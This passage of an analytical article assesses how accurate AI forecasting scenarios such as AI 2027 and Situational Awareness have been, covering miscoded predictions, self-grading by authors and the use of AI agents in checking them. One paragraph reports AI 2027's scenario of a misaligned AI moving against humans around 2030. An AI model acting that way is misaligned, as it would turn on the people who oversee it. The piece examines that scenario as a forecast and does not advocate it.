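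The misses also did not run clearly in one direction. Across the three background subjects, the writers expected too little eight times and too much six times. Adding more social upheaval would have made the forecasts of propaganda, public concern and Chinese centralisation less accurate. Forecasts about rival developers were the exception. Both *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* overestimated the leaders' advantage over some of their competitors, and neither underestimated a leader's advantage by much.

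Several codes are debatable. Chip controls count as a miss because they came two years earlier than predicted, but Kokotajlo clearly foresaw the conflict. The speed-up of AI research would have counted as "too much" in February and moved to the opposite code only after METR's report in November. The choice of predictions also matters, because graders prefer claims with a number or a date, and scenario writers give these more often for technology than for politics.

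Forecasters outside this small group made different mistakes. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI's capabilities most, and that experts had underestimated them less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They were much more accurate about the economy than about AI, the reverse of what critics of single-factor scenarios would expect.

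### Who did the grading, and what remains untested

Authors graded much of this record themselves. Kokotajlo reviewed his own scenario with Collier, his team graded *AI 2027* twice, and the State of AI Report has always graded its own predictions. Self-grading doesn't seem to have made the *AI 2027* grades generous. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outsider's review from that autumn, put the world only about a month behind the scenario after six months, or at roughly 83 percent of its pace. The team's own estimate of the pace a few months later was 65 percent.

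Most outside graders worked alone from public information, and AI did much of the checking. The person who runs the tracker uses AI agents to gather evidence and approves every status change. Claude did the substantive analysis for the March review of Aschenbrenner's essay. An AI model can check a revenue figure quickly, but it has no more access to non-public information about companies or governments than other outsiders do.

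The most disputed predictions in *AI 2027* are for dates that have not yet arrived. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. The scenario's successes so far are little evidence for that. A reader of Second Thoughts described the scenario as two stories, one in which AI improves much as before until early 2027 and another in which it suddenly takes over most office work. The first could come true without the second. The same reader thought *AI 2027* greatly underestimated the unrest that mass job losses would cause.

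Kokotajlo told Collier that his success with the 2021 scenario should carry some weight, "but not infinite". He said *AI 2027* looks fewer years ahead but is harder to get right because it covers more technological transitions, including new kinds of AI and an intelligence explosion. The argument about whether anyone can keep up with the leading AI depends on those later transitions. The scenario places most of the responses by rivals and governments in 2027, so that year will provide the first direct evidence.
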